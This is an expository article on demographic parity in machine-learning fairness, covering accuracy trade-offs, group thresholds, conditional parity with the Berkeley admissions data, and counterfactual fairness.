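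The algebra proves that a perfect classifier can fail demographic parity. It does not prove that anything is wrong with demographic parity, because the proof does not mention fairness. The objection needs further premises:

1. The groups have different base rates.
2. The labels are right.
3. Decisions that match the right labels are fair.
4. Therefore, demographic parity rules out a fair classifier.

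If base rates differ between groups, the perfect classifier fails demographic parity. That classifier is still fair if the labels are right and matching them is fair, so demographic parity cannot be a requirement for every fair classifier. The argument has less force against an auditor who treats unequal selection rates only as a reason to investigate, since the investigation might find the difference justified.

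Anyone with the labels can check whether base rates differ between groups, though a small sample may leave doubt about the wider population. If the base rates are equal, the perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity and the objection does not arise. Comparing base rates does not show whether the labels are accurate. Biased and honest recruiters can both produce different base rates, and a classifier that reproduces their judgements will fail demographic parity in either case.

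Hardt, Price and Srebro's remark assumes that the labels are right and that matching them is fair, and both premises are disputed. Saying that the ideal predictor "represents the actual outcome" is a claim about the label, while saying that it is hardly discriminatory is a moral judgement. A critic could block the argument by refuting either premise, but that would not show that demographic parity is the right criterion.

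The assumption that labels are unbiased is more plausible for some decisions than for others. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak consider it realistic for labels that record whether people repaid their loans, but not for labels that record past hiring decisions. Grazioso and colleagues give a medical example in which clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of predicted illness for women and men, because the illness may be more common in one sex. If a reliable test established who was ill, few people would object to a classifier that matched its results. At the hypothetical employer, by contrast, recruiters may have overlooked suitable people in group B, and a perfect classifier would then repeat their mistakes.

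More accurate labels would not settle whether decisions that match them are fair. Someone could agree that exactly 30 people in group B are suited to the job and still object to selecting only those 30, perhaps because the group had less access to training.

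## What equal selection rates cost and what they let through

When base rates differ, an employer must make some errors to equalize selection rates, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum number. Real classifiers can lose about as much accuracy as a perfect one would, or much less, depending on the data and the method.

### The minimum number of errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. Consider one group in which a share p is suited and the employer selects a share q. If q is smaller than p, the employer rejects suited people who make up at least p − q of the group. If q is larger, it selects unsuited people who make up at least q − p. The group's error rate is therefore at least |q − p|. Under parity, q is the same in both groups, so

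Err_a + Err_b ≥ |p_a − q| + |q − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

The last step holds because a detour through q cannot be shorter than the direct distance between the base rates. The two error rates thus add up to at least the base-rate gap, whatever algorithm the employer uses, and at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. If the selection rates may differ by ε, the same reasoning gives

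Err_a + Err_b ≥ |p_a − p_b| − ε.

In the hiring example, the base rates are 60% and 30% and each group has 100 applicants, so exact parity requires at least 30 errors in 200 decisions. Tolerating a difference of 10 percentage points lowers the minimum to 20. Under the four-fifths rule the minimum is 18, which the employer reaches by selecting all 60 suited people in group A and 48 people in group B, 18 of them unsuited. Meeting the rule by cutting group A's selection rate instead would mean rejecting 23 suited people.

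The bound adds the two groups' error rates, so it gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Suppose that 900 people apply from group A and 100 from group B, and that the base rates are still 60% and 30%. The employer can select all 540 suited people in group A and 60 people in group B, of whom 30 are suited. It then makes only 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, although the error rate in group B is 30%.

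Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, gives a formula for a classifier that knows every label. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is the smaller group's share of the applicants multiplied by the reduction in the selection gap. This is 0.5 × 0.30 = 15% with equal groups and 0.1 × 0.30 = 3% with groups of 900 and 100. Changing only the smaller group's selection rate achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. An employer with exactly 570 places, one for each suited applicant, can't do that. It must select 57% of each group, so it rejects 27 suited people in group A and selects 27 unsuited people in group B.

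### Who bears the errors

With 100 applicants in each group, any common selection rate from 30% to 60% can keep errors to the minimum of 30, but which applicants are misclassified depends on the rate.

| Common selection rate | Suited people rejected in A | Unsuited people selected in B | True positive rate in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 45% | 15 | 15 | 75% | 67% |
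| 60% | 0 | 30 | 100% | 50% |

At a selection rate of 30%, half of the suited applicants in group A lose a job they would have had under the perfect classifier, and nobody in group B gains one. At 60%, no suited applicant loses a job, but the employer pays for 30 unsuited employees, who may also suffer if they fail in the job. An employer that worries more about bad hires than about missing good ones will prefer 30%, so a parity requirement on its own may do nothing for the group it is supposed to help.

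Employers may also leave places empty. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) simulates hiring from two groups, where the signals of one group's quality are biased. When the bias was strong, the best policy under parity gained nothing from having more than about six places, because filling more would have broken the parity constraint.

### Group-specific thresholds

A real employer has to work with probabilities, so the most accurate way to satisfy parity is to rank applicants within each group by their chance of being suited and take the same share from the top of each ranking. This usually means a different threshold for each group. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) extended earlier work by Corbett-Davies and colleagues to show that such thresholds are also best when the law or an auditor allows selection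 rates to differ by some amount or ratio.

The unconstrained rule selects everyone whose chance of being suited is above 50%. To equalize selection rates, the employer must reject more people in group A or select more in group B. Switching the decision for a person whose chance is s adds |2s − 1| expected errors, which is 0.02 for someone with a 51% chance and 0.8 for someone with a 90% chance. Switching the people nearest 50% first therefore adds the fewest expected errors, and it amounts to raising group A's threshold and lowering group B's.

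The common selection rate still has to be chosen. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, derive the condition for the best one. If the aim is accuracy and the scores vary smoothly, the condition is

n_a(2t_a − 1) + n_b(2t_b − 1) = 0,

where n is a group's size and t its threshold. At the best rate, selecting slightly more people from both groups would reduce errors in one group by as much as it increased them in the other. With groups of equal size, the thresholds are equally far from 50%, for example 60% and 40%. With groups of 900 and 100, they might be 51% and 41%.

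Parity can add many errors when few people have close to a 50% chance of being suited, as with the practical test in the hiring example. Applicants who pass have a 90% chance of being suited, and those who fail have a 15% chance. The most accurate rule under parity selects everyone who passes, plus 40 of the 80 people in group B who failed, drawn at random. Each of these 40 adds 0.7 expected errors, so the total rises from 26 to 54. If each had a 45% chance of being suited, selecting them would add only four expected errors.

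### Hiding group membership from the classifier

Group-specific thresholds require the decision maker to use each person's group, which discrimination law often restricts. Many developers have therefore tried to achieve parity with methods that use group membership during training but not in the finished classifier. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. They proved that these methods can never be more accurate than group-specific thresholds with the same selection rates.

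If the other features reveal everyone's group exactly, a sufficiently flexible method of this kind can reproduce the group-specific thresholds indirectly. If they reveal it only partly, the classifier favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience. On average, men had 11 years of experience and women had five, and women had longer hair. An unconstrained classifier was 96% accurate, but women's selection rate was 26% of men's. A method that hid sex from the classifier raised the ratio to 105% by rewarding long hair, and accuracy fell to 74%. Several women with at least 12 years of experience were no longer selected because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair now were.

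The researchers then used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for women and men were almost equal, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's positive labels to negative. The method switched 43 students from admission to rejection, five of them women. Group-specific thresholds could reach a selection ratio of about 100% with less than a 1% drop in accuracy, while the method that hid gender reached at most 77.6%.

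A formula makes the mechanism clearer. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the best classifier under a parity constraint adjusts its threshold person by person. When the aim is accuracy and the constraint limits the difference in selection rates, their result amounts to selecting a person with features x if

P(Y=1 | X=x) > 1/2 + λ × (P(A=a | X=x) − P(A=a)).

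Here a is the favoured group, and a larger λ pushes the selection rates closer together. If the features include group membership, P(A=a | X=x) is 0 or 1 and the rule gives one threshold per group. Otherwise, anyone whose features are typical of group a faces a higher threshold, including members of the other group. Menon and Williamson also show that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the chance of a positive label tracks the chance of belonging to a particular group.

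The problem also arises when the output is a number, such as a predicted salary. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, constructed a formula that satisfies parity without taking anyone's group as an input. They advise against using it because it relies on estimates of people's groups and produces bad predictions for people who resemble the other group.

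### Measured losses of accuracy

The Adult benchmark dataset contains US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on it together with an adversary, a second network that tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal representation. The first network learned to make this guess difficult. The selection gap fell from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A perfect classifier would have needed errors on about 5.4% of people to reach the same gap. The real network was already making errors, and many of the decisions it changed were probably borderline. Pushing harder shrank the gap by only another 0.4 points and raised error to 20.1%.

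Žliobaitė used a simpler method on the Adult dataset, changing some training labels so that women and men had equal base rates. A logistic regression trained on the changed labels lost 1.4 points of accuracy. Žliobaitė warns that such comparisons can mislead if the classifiers select different numbers of people, because the gap in selection rates shrinks when a classifier selects almost everybody or almost nobody.

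Other datasets have produced larger losses. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group-specific thresholds from the software toolkit Fairlearn in eight evaluations. One used 18,692 law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam, with white and minority students as the groups. The table compares three models from this evaluation with the results on Adult.

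| Study and model | Dataset | Selection gap before and after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Gordon, neural network | Adult | 18.9 to 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Žliobaitė, logistic regression | Adult | 17.6 to 6.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Narla, logistic regression | Law school | 32.9 to 1.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Narla, gradient boosting | Law school | 34.2 to 1.4 points | 15.9 points |
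| Narla, random forest | Law school | 33.6 to 1.2 points | 1.0 point |

The random forest achieved almost the same reduction as the other two models with a small fraction of the loss in performance. This may be partly because Narla's thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases, whereas the original models used default thresholds. The reported losses therefore reflect both parity and the change of objective, and probably overstate the loss due to parity alone.

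On MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, the losses were between 7.1 and 13.3 points. They were at most 3.5 points on COMPAS and on newer census data, but Narla found that the thresholds left gaps of 16 to 20 points on COMPAS and 8 to 18 on the census data, even after excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) also reports a small loss on Adult, where halving the gap lowered accuracy by about 2%. On COMPAS, even small reductions in the gap often lowered accuracy by nearly 33%, although some models reduced the gap by up to a third with barely any loss. Narla's losses on COMPAS were much smaller, so the loss depends on the method as well as the data.

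Adjusting a finished model's outputs may work as well as training a model to be fair. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports that the most accurate unconstrained model, once its outputs were adjusted, matched or beat 1,000 trained models at every level of fairness. The paper tested equal error rates, but Lipton and colleagues' proof gives a reason to expect a similar result for equal selection rates.

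### Careless selection

Demographic parity also permits selections that are much worse than they need to be. Suppose the employer hires 40 people from each group. In group A, it studies the applications carefully and picks 40 suited people. In group B, it draws 40 names at random, of whom about 12 will be suited. Both selection rates are 40%, so the employer satisfies parity while making about 66 errors across the two groups. With equal care in group B, it could have hired all 30 suited people and 10 unsuited ones, reducing the total to 30 errors.

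The damage can outlast the hiring round, because the employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. Its records will show a success rate of 100% for group A and about 30% for group B, a gap of 70 points, which is more than twice the real difference in base rates. A manager who reads these records may conclude that people from group B are likely to perform badly, and a model trained on them may predict the same. Careful selection would have reduced the gap to 25 points, and a common selection rate of 30% could have eliminated it.

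A decision maker can satisfy parity by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a group, then later cite their bad record as a reason to reject the group. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Machine learning fairness notions* adds that selecting from the group at random is enough to create such a record, and that parity is particularly easy to game.

A company can choose carelessly from one group without meaning to harm it. *Classification* points out that a company that has mostly hired from one group understands that group better and has more data on it, so a trained model may make more errors in the other group. The company may also look for the wrong thing. In another example from *Fairness Through Awareness*, an organisation uses an interest in economics as a sign of talent. If the most talented members of one group tend to choose other subjects,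 the organisation picks the wrong people from that group, even if it selects from both groups at equal rates.

In the paper's remaining example, an employer hires equal shares of women and men but rejects every woman with children. The overall hiring rates for women and men would not show that this subset of women is excluded.

Defenders of parity can reply that nobody has to use it alone. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that making predictions as useful as possible under parity remedies some of parity's main weaknesses. In the example, an employer that wanted the fewest errors at a 40% selection rate would stop selecting at random from group B. This works only if the employer wants accurate decisions in both groups and has the information to make them. Checking those conditions requires labels, and one of parity's practical advantages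 is that it can be checked without them.

Equalizing selection rates can also make treatment worse for every group. Narla tested models that predicted default on loans from Lending Club, a US lender. Before the intervention, the gradient boosting model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers had defaulted. The switch to balanced accuracy probably contributed to the increase. An auditor who checked only the ratio would have judged the intervention a success.

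### Later effects on the groups

Selection can change base rates by changing people's prospects and behaviour. The economics paper *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to invest in skills that employers can observe only imperfectly. If employers expect few workers in a group to be skilled, they set a higher standard for that group. This reduces the return on investing, so fewer of its members invest and the expectation comes true. Requiring employers to assign groups to good jobs at equal rates can break this cycle. But it can also lead employers to lower the standard for the disadvantaged group so far that its members have little reason to invest, and the difference in skills persists.

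Hu and Chen (2018) reached a more favourable result in another labour market model. Liu and colleagues summarise it as showing that imposing demographic parity in a temporary labour market provably leads to an equitable long-term outcome in the permanent one.

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score if their chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only if that chance is above 80%. People whose chance of repayment is between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit on average from loans that the bank refuses.

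Parity helps the disadvantaged group if it makes the bank lend to more of its members. Lending further down the ranking starts to undo the benefit, and beyond a certain lending rate the group's average score falls. In this model, an unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score, provided its cutoff is above the score at which borrowers break even.

The size of the groups matters too. In a lending version of the hiring example, group A has 900 applicants, group B has 100, and the bank knows who will repay. The table shows the average change in credit score per applicant at three lending rates, each applied equally to both groups.

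| Common lending rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| 45% | +33.8 | 0 |
| 60% | +45 | −22.5 |

Between selection rates of 30% and 60%, each extra percentage point brings the bank nine borrowers from group A who repay and one from group B who defaults. If a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank will raise the rate to 60%, and group B's average score will fall. If a default costs ten times the profit, the bank will stop at 30%. Group B then gains the same amount as it would without parity, and the groups' scores stop drifting apart only because fewer people in group A get loans.

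Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times that profit. Equal true positive rates caused no decline in either case. But the researchers also found settings in which equal true positive rates harm the disadvantaged group and parity helps it. Parity is more likely to help if the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay, because the bank would otherwise lend it too little.

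These results depend on knowing how a loan affects its recipient, and they assume that a refusal leaves credit scores unchanged on average. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) doesn't need a known formula for the later effects, but the bank must collect data on what happened to applicants after earlier decisions, such as their savings two years later.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) also models who applies for loans, with people applying less often after their group has faced many refusals. It compares a lender that equalizes true positive rates with one that equalizes the groups' average wealth. Under equal true positive rates, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Equalizing wealth closed the wealth gap, and the lender still earned two thirds of the maximum profit. The paper did not test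 demographic parity. Its simulated borrowers also lose no wealth when they default, so it leaves out the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues found and may make generous lending look safer than it is.

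## Parity among comparable people: conditional and causal versions

Demographic parity compares whole groups, whose members may differ in ways that matter to the decision. Conditional demographic parity compares only people who share the value of a legitimate factor, such as a qualification. With Z for the factor, it requires

P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z, A=b), for every value z and all groups a and b.

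*Group Fairness Metrics* traces conditional parity to Kamiran and colleagues and illustrates it with pay. If women earn less than men on average because many women work fewer hours, equalizing average income would mean paying women more per hour than men. An auditor who conditions on working hours instead compares women and men who work the same number of hours.

The formula leaves out the label, yet a perfect classifier can satisfy it when base rates differ. Since Ŷ = Y, the classifier's selection rate among people with Z=z is simply their base rate. It therefore satisfies conditional parity exactly when

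P(Y=1 | Z=z, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Z=z, A=b), for every z.

The overall base rates can still differ, because one group may have more members at the levels of the factor where suited people are common.

### A certificate in the hiring example

Suppose the job requires a professional certificate, so only applicants who have one are suited. Group A still has 60 suited applicants and group B has 30. The table shows two ways the certificates might be distributed.

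| Case | Group | Certificate holders | Suited holders | Base rate among holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 1 | B | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 2 | A | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 2 | B | 60 | 30 | 50% |

In case 1, the perfect classifier selects 75% of certificate holders in each group and nobody else, so it satisfies conditional parity. The gap between the groups' overall selection rates, 60% and 30%, comes entirely from the difference in the share of people who hold certificates. In case 2, the perfect classifier selects 75% of certificate holders in group A and 50% in group B, so it fails conditional parity.

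The employer in case 2 can repair this by selecting 75% of holders in each group. The employer then selects all 60 suited people in group A and 45 people in group B, 15 of whom are unsuited. These 15 errors are the fewest possible with equal selection rates among holders, compared with 30 under ordinary demographic parity.

### How the factor brings the label back

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes a range of criteria between two extremes. If the auditor permits no factors, conditional parity is ordinary demographic parity. If the auditor permits every feature, the criterion matches "fairness through unawareness", which only requires developers to leave group membership out of the model. Any classifier that uses only the features then passes, because people with identical features receive identical decisions. Even the classifier that rewarded long hair in Lipton and colleagues'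 simulation would pass if the auditor conditioned on hair length and experience.

Using the label Y as the factor instead of Z gives separation, which every perfect classifier satisfies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives both criteria from one general condition: comparing groups among people with the same legitimate attributes gives conditional parity, and comparing them among people with a negative label gives equal false positive rates.

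Between these extremes, the choice of factor determines how much the label influences the result. If every suited person held a certificate and nobody else did, conditioning on the certificate would be the same as conditioning on the label. A critic who distrusts the label should then distrust the certificate too, especially if the same recruiters assigned the labels and awarded the certificates.

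### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example of conditioning comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which considered 12,763 applicants to 101 graduate departments in autumn 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women.

In a 1975 paper, Peter Bickel and colleagues investigated the gap by comparing women and men within each department, which Bhadane and colleagues interpret as a conditional version of demographic parity. The differences within departments were not significant. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and Bickel and colleagues attributed the overall gap to wider social biases rather than to the admissions committees.

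The six largest departments show how this can happen.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Together these departments admitted about 45% of men and 30% of women. More than half of the men applied to the first two departments, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching handout, adjusts for this difference by weighting each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women, so the gap reverses. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

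The entire reversal comes from department 1. Without it, both weighted averages are about 33%. Conditional parity requires equal rates in every department, and department 1 violates it by 20 percentage points in favour of women. Small numbers make some of the other comparisons unreliable. Only 25 women applied to department 2, so each decision changed their admission rate by four points.

### When the factor hides discrimination

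Conditioning on a factor can remove a gap between groups either because the factor is a legitimate reason for the gap or because the discrimination operates through it. Suppose an insurer refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods (called redlining in the United States), and most of their residents belong to one ethnic group. Among people with the same postcode, the refusal rate is identical for every group, so the insurer satisfies conditional parity with postcode as the factor. Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on such a proxy may mask a disparity.

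The discrimination can also happen before the decision being assessed. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect and argue that every later outcome it influences is unfair. In their example, gender unjustifiably affects how much researchers publish, and publications affect who gets a faculty position. Even if committees are right to reward publications, the resulting appointments are unfair with respect to gender. By the same reasoning, if a training college had turned away women, a certificate from that college would not justify a gender gap in hiring. The hiring outcome would be unfair, but the employer would not necessarily be to blame, since it might have treated every certificate holder alike.

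In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal raised a different problem, which is that something unrecorded might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a department, and 80 of the women but only 50 of the men are strong candidates, perhaps because weaker women were discouraged from applying. The department admits 60% of the strong women and 80% of the strong men, and 10% of the weaker women and 20% of the weaker men, so 50 women and 50 men get in. The department satisfies conditional parity even though a woman has a worse chance than an equally strong man.

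Bhadane and colleagues examined what the Berkeley data can show if such a hidden cause is possible. They used inequalities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. The test is to add two shares for each department, the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in, and the share of all female applicants who applied there and were rejected. If this sum, or the same sum with the sexes swapped, exceeds 100%, a hidden cause of this kind cannot explain the data and sex must have affected admissions directly. The Berkeley data satisfy the inequalities, so they are compatible with both discrimination and its absence.

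The inequalities could hardly have detected discrimination at Berkeley. Among applicants to the six largest departments, no department received applications from more than a third of the men or a third of the women, and the highest possible sum was about 44%. The data would have satisfied the inequalities even if the committees had admitted every man and rejected every woman. Investigators would need information about the applicants' qualifications to settle Kruskal's objection.

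### Choosing the factor

Mathematics cannot establish that a factor is legitimate. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) points out that earlier work takes permissible factors from law or expert knowledge, and that these factors can encode historical unfairness. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, describe two proposals for who should choose the factors. Kamiran and colleagues assign the choice to legal or subject experts, while Wachter and colleagues want courts to decide in each case.

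Kamiran and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factor is correlated with both group membership and the label. If it is, it may explain some of the gap. This check can rule out irrelevant factors, since a factor unrelated to group membership cannot explain a difference between groups. But it cannot distinguish an explanation from a proxy, since in the redlining example postcode would be strongly correlated with both ethnicity and past refusals.

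Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues faced this difficulty in their experiments. They considered the correlations but had no access to experts, and they described their final choices as arbitrary. They chose prior convictions for predicting reoffending, education for income, and grades for law school admission. Each choice is open to challenge. Convictions, for example, depend partly on where the police look for crime.

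Traag and Waltman's definitions imply a more demanding check. An analyst would draw the causal paths from group membership to the factor and ask whether each step is justified. At Berkeley, the analyst would ask why women applied to the more selective departments. The check makes the disagreement explicit but may not resolve it. Traag and Waltman accept that no data can show whether an effect is justified.

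### Conditional demographic disparity

Conditioning on departments at Berkeley produces up to 101 comparisons. Conditional demographic disparity combines them into one number. It starts from the demographic disparity of a group:

DD = the group's share of all rejections − the group's share of all selections.

A positive value means the group makes up more of the rejected people than of the selected ones. An auditor calculates DD separately at each level i of the factor and averages the results, weighting each by the number of people nᵢ at that level:

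CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ × DDᵢ,

where n is the total number of people. This formula appears in AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud computing services. AWS also offers a version for a model's decisions. Legal scholars proposed the measure with European discrimination law in mind.

In the hiring example, the perfect classifier rejects 110 people, 70 of them from group B, and selects 90, 30 of them from group B. Group B's DD is 70/110 − 30/90, or about 0.30. With the certificate as the factor, the calculation for certificate holders is as follows.

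| Case | Group B's share of rejected holders | Group B's share of selected holders | DD among holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 0 |
| 2 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 0.27 |

DD is undefined among people without a certificate because the classifier selects none of them. If the auditor counts it as zero because they all received the same decision, CDD is 0 in case 1 and 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.19 in case 2. Leaving these people out of the average would raise CDD in case 2 to 0.27.

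For women at the six largest Berkeley departments, DD is about 0.14 and CDD is about −0.02. The small negative figure combines disparities against women in departments 3 and 5 with disparities against men in the other four. A CDD of zero therefore does not prove conditional parity. A disparity against women in one department can cancel a disparity against men in another, so auditors also need the DD for each department.

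They should also check which formula their software uses. AIF360, a fairness toolkit, documents a function with the same name that averages over demographic groups instead of levels of a factor. With two groups of equal size, the two disparities always cancel, so the documented formula gives zero whatever the selection rates are.

### Counterfactual fairness

Conditional parity compares different people who share a factor. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person who belongs to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that

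Counterfactual fairness requires that the probability of each decision for people with the same features and group would be unchanged if their group were different. Formally, P(Ŷ_a = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ_b = y | X=x, A=a) for every decision y, all features x and all groups a and b, where Ŷ_b is the decision a person would have received had their group been b.

Ŷ_b is the decision that a person from group a would have received if they had belonged to group b, after any changes this would have caused in their features. The definition does not use the label, so it does not require accuracy.

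Calculating Ŷ_b requires a causal model, which consists of equations for how group membership and unobserved background variables U produce a person's features. Suppose, for example, that an applicant's test score equals their skill, plus 10 points if they belong to group A because the test suits that group. An applicant from group B scores 70. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from the evidence. Here the applicant's skill is 70.
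2. Change the group to A in the equations and leave the skill as it is.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. The score becomes 80.

An employer that selects everyone above 75 rejects this applicant but would have selected them if they had belonged to group A, so the rule violates counterfactual fairness. The employer can satisfy the criterion by subtracting 10 points from the scores of group A, which means using group membership in the decision. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about a car insurer. If people of one race prefer red cars but drive no less safely, a formula based on car colour alone is unfair to them, and the insurer may need to include race in the formula to correct this.

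A perfect classifier violates counterfactual fairness when group membership causally affects the label. Kusner and colleagues imagine a bank that must predict who will default. An employer's prejudice keeps some qualified members of one group out of work, and unemployment makes people default. A person might therefore default who would have repaid as a member of another group. The perfect classifier's decision equals the label, so the decision would also differ if the person belonged to that other group. Kusner and colleagues accept that the default really happened and is the ideal measure for the bank's purposes, but under their criterion the bank still may not base its decision on the default. They suggest using variables that group membership does not affect.

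Equal base rates do not guarantee that the perfect classifier satisfies the causal version. Suppose group membership makes ten people unsuited who would otherwise have been suited, and ten others suited who would otherwise have been unsuited. The base rates remain equal, so the perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity, but those 20 people would have received a different decision in the other group.

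Kusner and colleagues also define a path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, which disregards effects along causal paths the analyst considers fair. Choosing those paths is the causal counterpart of choosing a legitimate factor. They would accept the higher rejection rate of women at Berkeley if it arose only because women freely chose more competitive subjects. Bhadane and colleagues show that, if there are no hidden common causes, testing this version at Berkeley amounts to comparing women and men within departments. Ordinary counterfactual fairness would require equal admission rates overall, which Berkeley did not have. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people with the same inferred background variable, such as skill in the test example.

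### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent, and offered a theorem for each direction of the equivalence. They therefore considered it inconsistent that many researchers praised the first while dismissing the second as simple and flawed.

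The first theorem is that a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies demographic parity. The proof requires the background variables to be independent of group membership. If changing someone's group cannot change the decision about them, the decision depends only on the background variables. These have the same distribution in every group, so the decisions do too.

Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem is that developers can turn any classifier satisfying demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. They treat the classifier's output as the estimated background variable and define a new classifier that repeats it. Because the original classifier satisfies demographic parity, the estimate is independent of group membership, as the theory requires. Changing the group while holding the estimate fixed leaves the decision unchanged.

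Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original proposal, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts the first theorem only for the special case in which group membership shares no causes with the other variables and the classifier uses only background variables. Suppose instead that the sensitive attribute is disability and a classifier selects people by age. Acquiring a disability does not change anyone's age, so the decisions are counterfactually fair. Selection rates still differ, because disability is more common among older people. Kusner and colleagues suggest that analysts who find this counterintuitive should consider protecting age as well, though Silva stresses that the definition does not require it.

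Against the second theorem, Silva gives a counterexample in which scores follow a bell curve in each group. A classifier standardizes them by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

The standardized scores have the same distribution in both groups, so they satisfy independence. Counterfactual fairness also requires each person to have the same standardized score in either group. Whether they do depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores a person would get in the two groups. Someone one standard deviation above their own group's average would also be one standard deviation above average in the other group if ρ = 1, but only half a standard deviation above, on average, if ρ = 0.5. In the second case, individual results would vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.87. Nobody can measure ρ, even by experiment, because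 each person's score is observable in only one group.

According to Silva, the error in the second proof is the invented background variable. Calling a classifier's output a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. Rosenblatt and Witter themselves call their causal model trivial, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that the result can fail when someone specifies the causal model in advance. Their theorem shows that a developer can always invent a causal model in which the classifier looks fair, but it gives no reason to think that the model describes the applicants.

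They also compared algorithms on law school data and two other datasets. Two simple methods that enforce demographic parity beat three methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. But one of those three existing methods used every feature except the protected attributes, while the original method allows only features that those attributes do not affect. Silva calls these two approaches diametrically opposed, so this part of the comparison is weak evidence about counterfactual fairness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the claimed equivalence as an established result.

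In the special case that Silva accepts, the first theorem still lets an auditor conclude from unequal selection rates that a classifier violates counterfactual fairness, without working out anyone's counterfactual decision. A perfect classifier therefore fails both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness in this case whenever base rates differ. Equal selection rates do not show that a classifier is counterfactually fair, because a particular person might still have received a different decision in the other group.

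## Why ignoring labels makes a criterion normative

A descriptive statement is about how things are, and a normative one is about how they should be. Strotherm and colleagues argue that demographic parity and related criteria are normative because they ignore the labels. Whoever adopts such a criterion decides how to divide favourable decisions between groups, for example to carry out a policy, and may accept more errors to achieve that division.

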